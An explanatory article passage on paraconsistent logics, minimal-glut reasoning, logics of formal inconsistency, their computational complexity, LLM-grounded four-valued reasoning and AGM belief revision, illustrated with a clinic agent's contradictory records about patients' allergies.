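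Priest proved that minimal LP gives the same conclusions as classical logic whenever the premises are consistent, and that it entails everything only if LP does. That would require entries that force every basic statement to be a glut. The same approach works with gaps. *Multiple-Valued Logics for Reasoning with Uncertainty* (Arieli, 1999) covers both Belnap's logic and minimal LP in a general framework for choosing among models. An agent can therefore keep all four values and still assume as few gluts as possible.

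However, minimal LP still misses some conclusions one might want. Suppose the clinic sends a follow-up letter to every patient with a penicillin allergy, and also to every patient without one. Ana should get a letter however the dispute ends. But minimal LP does not entail this, because a glut about her allergy makes both rules at least true even if she gets no letter. Coste-Marquis and Marquis give an example of this form in *Complexity Results for Paraconsistent Inference Relations* and show that a variant by Philippe Besnard and Torsten Schaub handles it. The variant prefers models that make as many entries as possible plain *true*. Sending the letter makes both rules plain *true*, so the conclusion follows. But the variant's answer depends on how the store divides its entries. If the store joined them all into one "and" statement, the dispute would make the whole statement *both* whether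 or not Ana got a letter, and the agent could no longer conclude that she should get one.

### Taking conclusions back

Suppose Ben's mother phones to say that his rash did come from peanuts. The store then contains both r and "not r", so r is *both* in every model. Since "r or s" is now at least true even if s is *false*, a model without a latex reaction survives step 3, so the agent has to withdraw its conclusion about latex.

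This cannot happen in classical logic, FDE or LP, which are all monotonic, meaning that new premises never invalidate an old conclusion. Minimal LP is non-monotonic, which suits a store that keeps growing. The conclusion about latex depended on the assumption that nobody disputed the peanut result, which the phone call showed to be wrong. In LP the conclusion would not have followed even before the call, while in classical logic it would still have followed afterwards, along with every other statement.

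Sometimes an agent has to withdraw a conclusion even though nothing new has arrived. Adaptive logics, which the Belgian logician Diderik Batens pioneered, model this kind of reasoning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an abstract example that we can shorten and move to a hospital ward:

- Ben has surgery on Tuesday.
- If Ben has surgery on Tuesday, he is fasting that morning.
- Ben is not fasting that morning.
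- Ben is fasting that morning, or he needs a breakfast tray.

From the last two entries, the agent infers that Ben needs a tray. It then applies the rule about surgery and infers that he is fasting. The store now supports both that he is fasting and that he is not, so the conclusion about the tray no longer holds. Minimal LP does not entail that Ben needs a tray either. The entries leave open whether the surgery or the fasting is the glut, so minimal LP keeps models of both kinds, and in one of them he needs no tray. But an agent that answered the kitchen before applying the rule would already have sent the wrong instruction.

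An agent that reasons this way should therefore record which statements it assumed to be undisputed when it reached each conclusion. If it stores "Ben's rash came from latex" as an ordinary entry, that entry will remain even after his mother's call.

Summarising the store can do more damage. Beall (2012) points out in *Why Priest's reassurance is not reassuring* that valid steps in minimal LP do not always chain together. The contradiction "p and not p" entails "(p and not p) or q" but does not entail q. On its own, the longer statement does entail q, because it has a model with no gluts, and q is true in every such model. An agent that kept the longer statement and deleted the entries behind it would conclude that the clinic opens at noon, so an ordinary clean-up of the memory would bring back explosion.

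Beall uses the same inference against Priest's proposal to make minimal LP a universal logic. If "p and not p" is true, as Priest thinks some contradictions are, then "(p and not p) or q" is true whatever q is. Minimal LP can therefore lead from this true premise to q even when q is untrue. Restricting minimal LP to theories that contain at least one side of each of their "or" statements would leave it with no use. LP makes "A or not A" a logical truth for every A, so such a theory would already contain A or "not A" in every case.

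This is a serious problem for someone who believes in true contradictions. It matters less to the clinic, where nobody thinks Ana both is and is not allergic. If a reliable source told the clinic that either this contradiction was true or Ben was diabetic, the clinic would be right to conclude that Ben was diabetic.

### Marking the statements that behave consistently

Minimal LP assumes that a statement is consistent unless the entries rule this out. Logics of formal inconsistency require somebody to say so. They grew out of systems that Newton da Costa developed in Brazil in the 1960s, and Carnielli and Marcos, in *A Taxonomy of C-systems*, set out the general theory. These logics have an operator, usually written as a small circle, that applies to a single statement. "∘A" means that A is consistent, or behaves classically. Grandinetti and Rodrigues (2026), in *A Kleene-inspired sequent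 system for a minimal logic of evidence and truth*, list three conditions that define the family:

- For some A and B, the premises A and "not A" do not entail B.
- For some A and B, neither "∘A and A" nor "∘A and not A" entails B.
- For every A and B, the premises ∘A, A and "not A" together entail B.

The third condition brings explosion back for marked statements, which restores disjunctive syllogism for them. Suppose the store contains "A or B", "not A" and ∘A. If B holds, we have our conclusion. If A holds, then A, "not A" and ∘A together entail anything, including B. So B follows in either case. Marking "Ben's rash came from peanuts" as consistent lets the agent conclude that the rash came from latex. The contradiction about Ana's penicillin allergy stays unmarked, so it doesn't entail everything.

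LP cannot express this mark with "not", "and" and "or". The formula "not both A and not A" fails because it is a logical truth of LP, so it is at least true even of Ana's disputed allergy. The logic LFI1 therefore extends LP with an operator that marks gluts, and a statement counts as consistent if it lacks that mark. In *Formal Inconsistency and Evolutionary Databases*, Carnielli, Marcos and de Amo (2000) developed LFI1 for inconsistent data. An evolutionary database is one whose rules can change over time. If a clinic begins to require exactly one named doctor per patient, old records that list two become contradictory even though nobody has edited them.

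Grandinetti and Rodrigues add the mark to FDE instead. In their logic, ∘A means that the evidence about A is conclusive, whether it supports A or not A. A marked statement cannot be a gap either, so the mark also restores "A or not A". *Semantical Investigations on Non-classical Logics with Recovery Operators* (2021) describes two operators, one for evidence that is not contradictory and one for evidence that is not missing. A clinic might well want both, since a patient's record can be free of conflicting reports about a latex allergy even if nobody has tested for it.

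Grandinetti and Rodrigues's system has no rule for introducing ∘A as a conclusion, so in practice the mark has to be included in the premises. A person or some part of the agent must decide which statements to mark.

The storage program could mark every basic statement that has reports on only one side. This takes little computation and requires no judgment, but it fails in the case of Ben's breakfast. The store has one report that he has surgery and one that he is not fasting, so the program would mark both statements. The mark on the surgery statement lets the agent apply the rule and infer that he is fasting. This contradicts the marked statement that he is not fasting, so explosion returns and every statement follows. Wrongly marking a statement is therefore worse than leaving one unmarked, which only prevents the agent from making an inference.

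A language model could instead judge which entries are reliable. But basing the marks on the model's confidence would be risky, because confidence was a poor sign of conflict in the tests on conflicting health documents described earlier.

The safest choice seems to be a person or procedure with the authority to settle a question, such as the clinic that performs skin tests. This also fits the reading of the mark as conclusive evidence. Such marks would be scarce, and the agent would recover disjunctive syllogism only where somebody had certified a statement. For most entries it would still be as cautious as FDE or LP. An unmarked statement need not be in dispute, though. In one of the logics that *Possibilistic Logic over a Logic of Formal Inconsistency* (2026) describes, a statement can count as inconsistent even if the store does not contradict it.

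A later report may contradict even a certified statement. The agent must then remove the certification mark or reject the report, because keeping both would let it derive any statement. Removing the mark and alerting whoever set it is better, since rejecting the report without a trace would lose a claim, much as a silent overwrite does. Most paraconsistent logics describe the store at a single moment and leave such changes to an outside program. Ongaratto and van Ditmarsch extend LFI1 so that the logic itself can represent the arrival of information, including lies and mistakes, and the recovery from them. A builder could use such a logic to predict how a given series of reports would change the store.

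### What tolerance costs to compute

Complexity theory classifies problems by how fast the work can grow with the size of the input in the worst case. Three classes matter here:

- **P** contains the problems that a program can solve in a time bounded by a fixed power of the input's size, such as its square or cube.
- **coNP** contains the problems where every "no" answer has a short proof that a program can check quickly. Classical entailment is one, because a single countermodel shows that a conclusion does not follow. Finding the countermodel may still take exponentially long with any known method.
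- **Πp2** is a larger class, in which checking a proposed countermodel can itself require solving a problem as hard as classical entailment.

A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as every other problem in it. Coste-Marquis and Marquis worked out which classes the main paraconsistent logics belong to, building on earlier results by Levesque and by Cadoli and Schaerf. The table adds classical logic for comparison. Its last column is for stores in conjunctive normal form, where each entry is a basic statement, the denial of one, or several of these joined by "or". All the numbered and bulleted entries about Ana and Ben above can be written in this form.

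| Logic | Any entries, any question | Conjunctive normal form, question about one basic statement |
|---|---|---|
| Classical | coNP-complete | coNP-complete |
| FDE and LP | coNP-complete | in P |
| Minimal LP | Πp2-complete | Πp2-complete |

FDE and LP are thus as hard as classical logic in general, but easier for stores in this form (unless P and NP turn out to be equal). The agent can test whether s follows in one pass through the store. It sets s to *false* and every other basic statement to *both*. If every entry is then *true* or *both*, the assignment is a countermodel and s does not follow.

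The test also shows why finding the answer takes so little computation. Every other basic statement is *both*, so an entry that mentions one is at least true. An entry that contains "not s" is *true*. Only an entry that consists of s alone can fail, so the agent can confirm a basic statement only if somebody has already entered it, which it can check by lookup without further reasoning.

Levesque (1984), in *A Logic of Implicit and Explicit Belief*, used a logic of this kind to separate what an agent explicitly believes from everything its beliefs imply. If both the store and the question are in conjunctive normal form, the time needed to check explicit belief grows at most with the product of their sizes. In FDE, an "or" statement follows from the store only if it contains every part of some stored entry. The agent can go from "peanuts or latex" to "peanuts or latex or wool", but it never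 combines two entries to get a shorter one. Disjunctive syllogism combines entries this way, and searching through such combinations can make classical reasoning slow. Cadoli and Schaerf (1996), in *On the complexity of entailment in propositional multivalued logics*, found further cases that a program can solve in polynomial time.

The speed disappears when entries or questions have other forms, because rewriting them in conjunctive normal form can make them exponentially longer. *A Logic of Limited Belief for Reasoning with Disjunctive Information* argues that the approach's treatment of "or" is too strong in some contexts and too weak in others.

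Minimal LP recovers the missing inferences but is harder than classical logic, unless several complexity classes believed to be distinct are in fact the same. Coste-Marquis and Marquis identify two reasons. First, the agent has to consider every model with minimal gluts, and there can be exponentially many. Second, even after finding a model in which s fails, the agent must show that no other model has a smaller set of gluts, and there may be exponentially many candidates. Using conjunctive normal form helps with neither problem. On their pessimistic reading, all the logics they studied are either very cautious or highly intractable.

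These are worst cases, and a particular store may be easier to handle. If two groups of entries have no basic statements in common, the agent can find their minimal models separately. To answer a question about Ben's rash, it needs only the entries connected to that question, however many disputes there are about other patients. The danger is greater when long chains of rules connect the whole store, because a dispute in one place may then affect which gluts are necessary elsewhere.

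LFI1 avoids the extra complexity. It is the older logic J3 with different basic symbols, and Coste-Marquis and Marquis show that entailment in J3 is coNP-complete, the same as in classical logic. Reasoning in minimal LP requires working out which statements can be consistent, whereas in LFI1 someone has already marked them, which shifts some of the work to whoever sets the marks. If they mark every statement in the store, making sure that the marks won't cause an explosion requires checking the whole store for classical consistency, which is as hard as classical entailment.

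## A language model as the source for a four-valued reasoner

FDE, LP and related logics determine what follows from the reports in a store, but they don't supply the reports. Belnap expected people to do that. *Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations* (Allen, Chhikara and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model instead. When the reasoner needs a value for a basic statement such as "Valium is a sedative", it queries the model, then uses a paraconsistent logic to draw conclusions from the answers.

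In this approach, the reasoner handles every "and", "or" and "all", and the language model only judges basic statements one at a time. Allen and colleagues write that "we get a logic to reason using an LLM". In most other attempts to combine language models with logic, the model either writes out the whole argument itself or translates a problem into formulas for a theorem prover.

### Two questions about each statement

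A model that must answer "true" or "false" cannot report evidence on both sides, or on neither. The reasoner therefore uses two separate prompts, one for whether the model can verify the statement and one for whether it can refute it. Each prompt tells the model to end with one of two fixed phrases, such as "REFUTED" or "CANNOT REFUTE", so that a program can read the result. The reasoner runs each prompt three times, takes the majority answer and stores the two answers as a pair.

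The pairs match Belnap's four values. A statement that the model verifies and does not refute is *true*, and one that it refutes and does not verify is *false*. A statement that it both verifies and refutes is a *glut*, and one that it neither verifies nor refutes is a *gap*. The method also allows for a reply that contains neither phrase, for instance because the connection failed, which makes nine pairs possible. No such reply occurred in 14,400 evaluations.

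A gap means something different here than it did for Belnap, whose computer recorded *neither* when nobody had mentioned a statement. One of the paper's examples is the statement that the discovery of America occurred in 1492. The model replied that the date fits European history but leaves out Indigenous peoples and the Norse, and it neither verified nor refuted the statement. It had plenty of information, and the gap apparently came from the word "discovery". An agent that treated this gap as missing information might search for more, which wouldn't help.

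The majority vote also discards some disagreement. If the model verifies a statement in two of three replies, the store records the same answer as if all three had agreed.

### Fixed answers and what they guarantee

A language model can give different answers to the same question, but a proof requires the answer to stay the same throughout. The reasoner uses tableaux, a method that divides a problem into cases and looks for a clash in each. Suppose one case assumes that the model can verify "ibuprofen is safe for the heart" and the other assumes that it can't. If the model answers "cannot verify" during the first case and "verified" during the second, both cases clash. The reasoner could then report a proof, although no single assignment of values rules out both cases.

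To prevent this, the program stores the model's answers in a cache. When a statement comes up again, the program uses the stored pair instead of querying the model. The reasoner can then treat the model as a table that assigns one pair to each basic statement.

The logic is Richard Angell's logic of analytic containment (AC), which is stricter than FDE. Like Parry's proposal, it blocks the step from p to "p or q", because q may be undefined and an undefined part makes the whole statement undefined. It also blocks disjunctive syllogism, by the same counterexample as in FDE. But the version used here has a better way to write general rules. "Every benzodiazepine is a sedative" is true only if the store contains no benzodiazepine that fails to count as a sedative. Given this rule, the reasoner can infer from "Valium is a benzodiazepine" that Valium is a sedative. FDE does not allow this inference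 when the rule is written as "not A or B".

Such a rule still applies when its condition is disputed, and its conclusion is not marked as disputed. The same is true of rules that a programmer keeps outside an FDE store.

Thomas Ferguson, one of the paper's authors, had proved in 2021 that a tableau system for AC is sound, meaning that it proves only what follows from the premises, and complete, meaning that it can prove everything that does. Allen and colleagues show that both properties survive when a model supplies the values. The argument has two halves:

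- Any table of cached answers is already one of the assignments that AC allows. An inference that is valid for all of AC's assignments is therefore valid for all the tables that a model could produce.
- Any assignment that AC allows could also be a cache. We can fill the cache with its values in advance, so that the reasoner never needs to ask the model. An inference that is valid for every possible cache is therefore valid for every assignment.

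The same inferences are valid in both settings, so Ferguson's proofs apply in both. But they don't rely on any fact about language models, so the theorems would still hold if the program tossed a coin for each answer and recorded the result.

These guarantees therefore don't ensure that the model's answers are true. They cover inferences that hold whatever the model outputs, but much of what a user wants from such a system depends on the answers themselves. For example, "Valium is addictive" does not follow from the rules in a store just because a model outputs it. To use the model's answers, the working reasoner adds a rule that brings them into a proof as extra premises. A conclusion that depends on one of these answers is only as reliable as that answer.

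The paper also lists the assumption that the program puts each formula into words faithfully, but the proofs don't depend on it. Bad wording makes the answers worse, but Allen and colleagues confirm in a letter to the journal's editors that it doesn't affect soundness or completeness.

### How good the answers were

Allen and colleagues tested the two-question method on 400 items each from GPQA and SimpleQA. GPQA contains difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, and SimpleQA contains short factual questions on subjects from history to video games. Each item paired a question with a proposed answer, and half of the proposed answers were correct. GPT-4o Mini wrote the wrong answers for SimpleQA.

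Three larger models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 4 Maverick) and three smaller ones (GPT-4o Mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 4 Scout) judged the items. For comparison, the models also answered a single question about whether the proposed answer was true or false.

The measure was macro-F1, which is the average of the F1 scores for two classes, right answers and wrong answers. Each F1 score combines the share of the model's verdicts for that class that are correct with the share of the class that the model identifies. A perfect score is 1.

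| Items | Models | Macro-F1, one question | Macro-F1, two questions | Answered, two questions | Gluts | Gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | larger | 0.633 | 0.699 | 59% | 30% | 11% |
| GPQA | smaller | 0.559 | 0.608 | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| SimpleQA | larger | 0.657 | 0.736 | 58% | 31% | 11% |
| SimpleQA | smaller | 0.570 | 0.624 | 50% | 30% | 20% |

On average, asking the second question raised macro-F1 by 0.062 and lowered coverage, the share of items given a definite verdict, by 0.456. The program abstained on every glut and gap.

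The two macro-F1 scores cover different items. The one-question score includes practically all 400, while the two-question score excludes those on which the program abstained. Almost any method will score better if it skips hard items. If we treat macro-F1 as roughly the share of correct verdicts, the larger models on GPQA give about 253 correct verdicts and 147 wrong ones with one question, and about 165 correct, 71 wrong and 164 abstentions with two. Using two questions therefore cuts wrong verdicts by about half, but also loses about a third of the correct ones.

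These figures suggest that the method abstained on sensible items. If the two methods agreed wherever both gave a verdict, the one-question method was right on only about 54% of the skipped items, little better than chance. The test can't show that the second question is a particularly good way to choose which items to skip. Allen and colleagues argue that it is better than relying on a model's stated confidence, which is often badly calibrated, but they did not run that comparison. A program could also ask the single question three times and abstain whenever the replies differed, which would take less computation.

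The average also includes some failures. With a prompt that included worked examples, GPT-4o Mini scored 0.538 on GPQA when asked one question and only 0.428 when asked two, even though it skipped half the items in the two-question version. It judged 46% of the proposed answers wrong and just under 3% right, when in fact half were right. Nearly all its other verdicts were gluts.

Gluts were more common than gaps, and the paper attributes them to contradictions in what a model has learned. The wording of the questions seems to matter at least as much. When asked directly about SimpleQA items, GPT-4o produced gluts 5.8% of the time and gaps 20.2% of the time. With longer prompts that included instructions to reason in steps, gluts rose to 56% and gaps vanished. The model had learned the same things in both cases, but the longer verification prompt included the instruction that the goal "is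 not to find fault", and the longer refutation prompt instructed it to build a case against the answer. Many of these gluts may show only that GPT-4o can argue either side when told to.

An agent that treats a glut as a warning would flag about one SimpleQA item in 17 with the short prompt and more than half with the long one. The paper also reports that gluts were most frequent for video games and least frequent for history, but its proportions imply only 11 questions about games and 14 about history.

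The tests took place in May 2025 on models from 2024 and early 2025, so the scores are a poor guide to current models. The difference between asking one question and asking two may also have grown or shrunk.

Asking two questions instead of one uses roughly twice as many tokens (the units of text that a model processes) and takes 2.6 to 3.0 times as long across all four groups in the paper's table. For the larger models on GPQA, an item took 36.7 seconds with two questions and 12.4 with one. In the paper's text, the estimate for tokens is the same, but the estimate for time is only roughly double.

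### Ninety-two gluts about medicines

When Allen and colleagues submitted the theory to a 2025 conference, they had no working reasoner. They have since built one and tried it on a store about the safety of medicines, with 28 general rules and 200 statements about particular drugs. They deliberately made some of the rules wrong, such as the rule that benzodiazepines, the class of sedatives that includes Valium, are not addictive.

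The reasoner uses forward chaining, applying the rules to the statements and then to the results until it finds nothing new. The 228 original entries produced 712 further statements, including "Valium is not addictive". GPT-4o then judged each new statement. It could not verify the Valium statement and refuted it, so the store held both an affirmation from its own rule and a denial from GPT-4o.

There were 92 such gluts. A rule that opioids are non-addictive produced 25 of them, one for each opioid in the store. Another 15 came from a rule that antipsychotics have no effect on metabolism, and 11 from a rule that beta-blockers are safe for people with asthma.

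These gluts differ from those in the factuality test, where the model contradicted itself by both verifying and refuting the same statement. Here GPT-4o answered consistently about Valium, but its answer conflicted with the store. An agent should treat the two kinds of glut differently, because somebody should check a stored claim that the model clearly refutes, while a self-contradictory answer doesn't help decide whether the claim is right.

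The example shows that a model can expose errors that a consistency check would miss. The false rule about benzodiazepines contradicts nothing else in the store, so even a perfect consistency checker would accept it. A similar error in a clinic's store would be a rule that amoxicillin is safe for people with a penicillin allergy. Amoxicillin is a penicillin, so a model with ordinary medical knowledge should flag the rule as false.

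The paper does not show how reliably the method finds such errors. It does not report how many of the 712 conclusions were false, so readers cannot tell how many errors GPT-4o missed or how many correct statements it wrongly refuted. The planted errors were also easy to detect, since it is well known that opioids are addictive.

The count of 92 overstates the number of separate mistakes, because one rule about benzodiazepines accounts for 11 of the 92, one for each drug in the class. Each glut applies only to the conclusion about one drug, and the faulty rule stays in force. If someone adds a twelfth benzodiazepine, the reasoner will again conclude that it is not addictive, and the model will have to contradict that conclusion again.

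Allen and colleagues stress that the store remained satisfiable, meaning that some assignment of values fits all its entries. According to its documentation, the reasoner *wKrQ* (Allen, 2025) stores the denial of "Valium is addictive" under a separate label from the affirmation, and the two can coexist. Gluts of this kind therefore could not have made the store unsatisfiable, however many there were.

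A classical reasoner would have faced explosion only if someone had added the model's denials to its premises. A simpler program could apply the rules classically, send each conclusion to GPT-4o and list the same 92 disagreements. The paraconsistent logic becomes useful if the agent has to keep working before anyone has reviewed that list, because the store can then hold both the rule's conclusion and the model's denial. Allen and colleagues leave a comparison with classical reasoning to future work.

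### Where the time went

The run took 760 seconds, of which the forward-chaining logic took 0.006. Judging the 712 new statements took 463 seconds and 4,272 calls to the model, six per statement. The tableau check, which also calls the model, took the remaining 297 seconds.

The paper attributes over 99% of the running time to the model. Its breakdown does not quite establish this, since it gives one combined figure for the tableau check's logic and model calls, but the difference between 0.006 seconds and 463 seconds is clear enough. Reasoning in AC is no harder than in classical logic in the worst case, and in a store of this size the logic takes almost no time compared with the questions put to the model.

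Each call also took only about a ninth of a second. In the factuality test, GPT-4o took about five seconds to judge a SimpleQA item with the short prompts. At that speed, the 712 statements would have taken about an hour.

Most of the calls do not depend on one another, so a program could send many at once. Allen and colleagues estimate that 50 parallel calls would cut the 463 seconds to under ten, and that stores of 10,000 to 100,000 statements are feasible. They have not tried a store of that size. Parallel calls would shorten the wait but would not lower the bill for an agent charged per call.

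### Wording, errors and new evidence

The reasoner passes each formula to the model unchanged, for instance "Nonaddictive(valium)". This works because the names are English words. If a database used the code "drug_0042" for Valium, the model could not tell what the code meant and should return a gap. Even with plain words, according to the paper, "Monitored(warfarin)" may produce a gap although the model has learned that patients on warfarin need regular blood tests. A builder can write a template for each kind of statement ("X treats Y") or have a language model phrase the formulas, at the risk of further errors.

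Better wording won't help with statements about particular people. No model has learned from its training data whether Ana is allergic to penicillin, so it should answer no to both questions. An agent's memory consists largely of such statements, about its users, their projects and their preferences, and the model can't serve as an independent source for them. Allen and colleagues suggest retrieving relevant documents and adding them to the prompt. Ana's relevant documents are the intake form and the hospital record, which already contradict each other. The model would then be basing its answers on evidence the store already has, and other tests have found that such answers are sensitive to the order of the evidence and how its sources are described.

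The model can be wrong even where it has knowledge. Allen and colleagues reply that a wrong verdict does no more damage than a wrong fact in any other store, and that gluts and gaps keep doubtful answers from passing as certain. The first point is fair, but the second depends on how many of the definite verdicts are wrong. By the scores in the table, between a quarter and two fifths of the definite verdicts in the factuality test were wrong. If the store and the model share an error, perhaps because both draw on the same outdated guideline, it produces no glut.

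Newer models still make confident errors, and abstaining more often doesn't necessarily remove them. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) reports how often models invented references when asked to supply them for biomedical passages. Claude Opus 4.6 almost never declined, and 18.5% of its responses were fabrications. Claude Opus 4.8 declined 52.1% of the time, and 10.2% of its responses were fabrications. Among the responses that offered a reference, however, about 19% of the older model's and 21% of the newer model's were fabrications. The prompts and settings varied between models, so the small difference means little, but the newer model seems to have been about as likely to withhold a good reference as a fabricated one.

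Cached answers can also become outdated, because soundness and completeness require the answers to stay fixed and the paper defines the cache as permanent. If the model verifies in January that a drug is safe in pregnancy and a regulator publishes a warning in March, the cache will still return January's answer.

The software is more flexible than the definition, because it can delete a cached answer and ask the model again. *bilateral-truth*, the package that manages the questions, also has a command that empties the whole cache. But asking the same model again is unlikely to help, because the model has not changed. Somebody has to put the regulator's warning into the prompt or switch to a newer model. The agent must also recheck whatever it concluded from the old answer, since the theorems assume that an answer stays the same throughout a piece of reasoning.

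Deleting the January answer is a silent overwrite. The cached pair records that the model verified the statement and did not refute it, but not the date, the model's name or the wording of the question. Once the pair is gone, nobody can find out why the agent told a patient in February that the drug was safe. A builder could avoid this by storing each answer as a dated report from a named model and having the reasoner use the latest one, keeping the values fixed during each proof.

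## Belief revision: restoring consistency with each new claim

The logics described so far leave both claims about Ana's allergy in the store and limit what follows from them. Belief revision theory keeps classical logic and changes the store instead. When a new claim conflicts with old ones, the agent gives up enough of the old ones to stay consistent. Most work in the field builds on the AGM model, named after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985.

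A good argument for belief revision is that an agent with a consistent store can use every classical inference, including the disjunctive syllogism that FDE blocks, without risking explosion. It never has to tell a doctor that Ana both is and is not allergic. AGM also aims to make each change as small as possible, so the agent should lose only beliefs that conflict with the new claim. If that works, the agent stays consistent by discarding a few beliefs, whereas under FDE it cannot rely on disjunctive syllogism for any statement in the store.

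### Three operations and six postulates

AGM represents an agent's beliefs as a belief set, K, which contains everything that follows from its members. K therefore includes trivia such as "Ana is allergic or the clinic opens at noon", and is infinite, so no store could hold it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006), the philosopher Isaac Levi read K as what an agent is committed to believing, which is more than it actually believes.

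Three operations change a belief set:

- **Expansion**, K + A, adds A and everything that now follows. It removes nothing.
- **Contraction**, K ÷ A, removes enough beliefs that A no longer follows. It adds nothing.
- **Revision**, K ∗ A, adds A and removes whatever would make the result inconsistent.

The Levi identity defines revision as contraction followed by expansion: K ∗ A = (K ÷ ¬A) + A, where ¬A means "not A". The agent first gives up ¬A and then adds A. The order matters because classical logic allows only one inconsistent belief set, the one that contains every sentence. An agent that added the hospital record first would end up with that set and could no longer tell which beliefs it had started with.

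Revision must satisfy six basic postulates.

| Postulate | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Closure | The result contains everything that follows from it | K ∗ A = Cn(K ∗ A), where Cn gives all consequences |
| Success | The agent accepts the new claim | A ∈ K ∗ A |
| Inclusion | The agent adds nothing beyond the new claim and what follows from it and the old beliefs | K ∗ A ⊆ K + A |
| Vacuity | If the new claim conflicts with nothing, the agent gives up nothing | If ¬A ∉ K, then K ∗ A = K + A |
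| Consistency | The result is consistent unless the new claim contradicts itself | If A is consistent, so is K ∗ A |
| Extensionality | The wording of the new claim makes no difference | If A and B are equivalent, K ∗ A = K ∗ B |

These six postulates give old beliefs little protection when a new claim conflicts with them. An agent can satisfy all six even if it responds to any conflict by forgetting everything except the new claim and its consequences. A dispute about Ana's allergy would then make it forget when the clinic opens. Later work therefore added conditions that protect beliefs unrelated to the new claim.

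### Making room for the hospital record

Suppose the agent believes four things before the hospital record arrives:

- Ana is allergic to penicillin (p).
- Ana had a rash after taking amoxicillin (r).
- Anyone who has a rash after taking amoxicillin is allergic to penicillin.
- The clinic opens at nine.

To accept "not p", the agent must first give up p. Deleting the first entry isn't enough, because p still follows from the rash and the rule. The agent must also give up one of those, and logic alone does not determine which.

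Gärdenfors proposed deciding by epistemic entrenchment, a ranking of beliefs by how useful they are in inquiry and deliberation. When the agent gives up p, it keeps another belief B only if "p or B" ranks above p. It keeps the rash, r, only if "p or r" ranks above p. The rule, applied to Ana, amounts to "p or not r". Adding "p or" to that changes nothing, so the agent keeps the rule only if "p or not r" ranks above p. Together, "p or r" and "p or not r" are equivalent to p, and under Gärdenfors's postulates a conjunction ranks exactly as high as its lower-ranked part. At least one of the two must therefore rank level with p, and the agent gives up the corresponding belief. If both rank level with p, it gives up both the rash and the rule.

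Gärdenfors suggested that general laws should usually outrank single facts, because they explain more. That works badly here, because the agent keeps the rule, accepts that Ana is not allergic, and infers that she never had the rash. A doctor would more likely keep believing that she had the rash, since somebody saw it, and conclude that the rule has exceptions.

The ranking therefore largely determines which beliefs the agent keeps, and AGM assumes that the agent already has one. Almeida and Casals (2026), in *From Doyle to AGM*, point out that the theory gives little guidance on how to obtain a ranking from users, data or experts. They also describe AGM operations as coNP-complete in the worst case, the same class as classical entailment.

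The example also assumes that the hospital record corrects a mistake. If the allergy has faded since Ana filled in the form, the right operation is called an update. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the difference with a table that holds either a book or a magazine, but not both. Someone who learns that the table holds a book can infer that there is no magazine, but they can't infer this if they learn instead that a person has since put a book there. Attaching a time to each belief is one way to handle both cases.

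### When the newest claim always wins

Under the success postulate, the agent believes the hospital record over the form because the record arrived second. If the form had arrived second, the agent would now believe that Ana is allergic. Belnap's computer, by contrast, records both claims, whichever arrives first.

Revision is more thorough than an overwrite. Replacing "allergic" with "not allergic" would leave the rash and the rule in the store, and a classical reasoner would derive the contradiction again. But a belief set does not record what the agent gave up. Camargo (2026), in *Study on Quantitative Dynamic Epistemic Logic for Belief Revision*, notes that after revising by a claim, an AGM agent believes the claim but has no belief that anyone told it so. If the belief set were all the agent kept, Ana's report would be lost, as in a silent overwrite.

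Success is also the most controversial of the six postulates. It requires the agent to accept even a claim that contradicts itself. One garbled document stating that Ana is and is not allergic would therefore make the agent believe everything.

Non-prioritised revision drops the requirement that the agent accept every new claim. In credibility-limited revision, the agent accepts a claim only if it belongs to a set of credible claims, and otherwise keeps its beliefs unchanged. In screened revision, which Makinson proposed, it rejects any claim that conflicts with a protected core of beliefs. In selective revision, it can accept part of a claim, for instance that Ana's skin test was negative, without accepting that she has no allergy.

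Booth and Varzinczak (2026), in *Interval Orders, Biorders and Credibility-limited Belief Revision*, study claims that become credible only with an explanation. Their example is "My five-year-old nephew had lunch with King Charles today". A listener may hold off on believing this, then accept it on learning that the King visited a local school. Booth and Varzinczak drop an assumption made in earlier versions of credibility-limited revision, that whatever follows from a credible claim is also credible. That assumption rules out the example, because the combined claim about the lunch and the school visit implies the lunch, which was not credible alone. A clinic might likewise refuse "not allergic" on its own but accept it with a dated test result.

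An agent that refuses a claim should still keep a record of it. Qin and Lu's P-Mem has an operation that keeps the current value and records the new claim as an unresolved alternative.

### What the agent was told and what it worked out

A belief set gives "Ana is allergic" and its consequence "Ana is allergic or the clinic opens at noon" the same status, although nobody would store the second for its own sake. Sven Ove Hansson and others therefore developed versions of the theory for belief bases, which contain the sentences an agent holds independently and need not contain their consequences. A derived belief disappears automatically if it loses its support in the base.

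Two agents can believe the same things for different reasons, and a belief base records the difference. Suppose both believe that Ana is allergic to an antibiotic and that she needs a different one. A surgeon told the first agent that she needs a different one. The second worked it out from her allergy and a rule that she needs a different one if and only if she is allergic. When both learn that she isn't allergic, the first still believes that she needs a different antibiotic, while the second concludes that she doesn't.

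A base also gives the agent a practical way to contract. The agent lists every minimal group of entries that implies the unwanted claim, then removes at least one entry from each group. For Ana's allergy, one group contains only the entry from the form, and the other contains the rash and the rule.

Unlike a belief set, a belief base can be inconsistent without including every claim, so the agent can add the hospital record first and remove entries afterwards. Consistency-enforcing theory therefore allows the store to hold contradictions temporarily, provided that nobody uses classical logic to draw conclusions from it before consistency is restored.

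Programs worked this way before AGM. Jon Doyle's truth maintenance systems of the late 1970s recorded which conclusions depended on which premises and withdrew a conclusion when its premises failed. *PACMI* (2026) describes a similar system for language-model agents, but a language model has to judge how new evidence bears on an old memory, because both are in ordinary prose. The system also gives each memory a degree of validity that affects its rank in searches, instead of marking it as simply in or out.

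### The dispute over recovery

The most disputed postulate for contraction is recovery: K ⊆ (K ÷ A) + A. If the agent gives up A and then adds it back, it must regain every belief it lost. The postulate is meant to prevent needless losses, and it suits simple cases. For example, someone who stops believing there is a dollar in their pocket, and then finds the dollar there, seems to return to their earlier beliefs.

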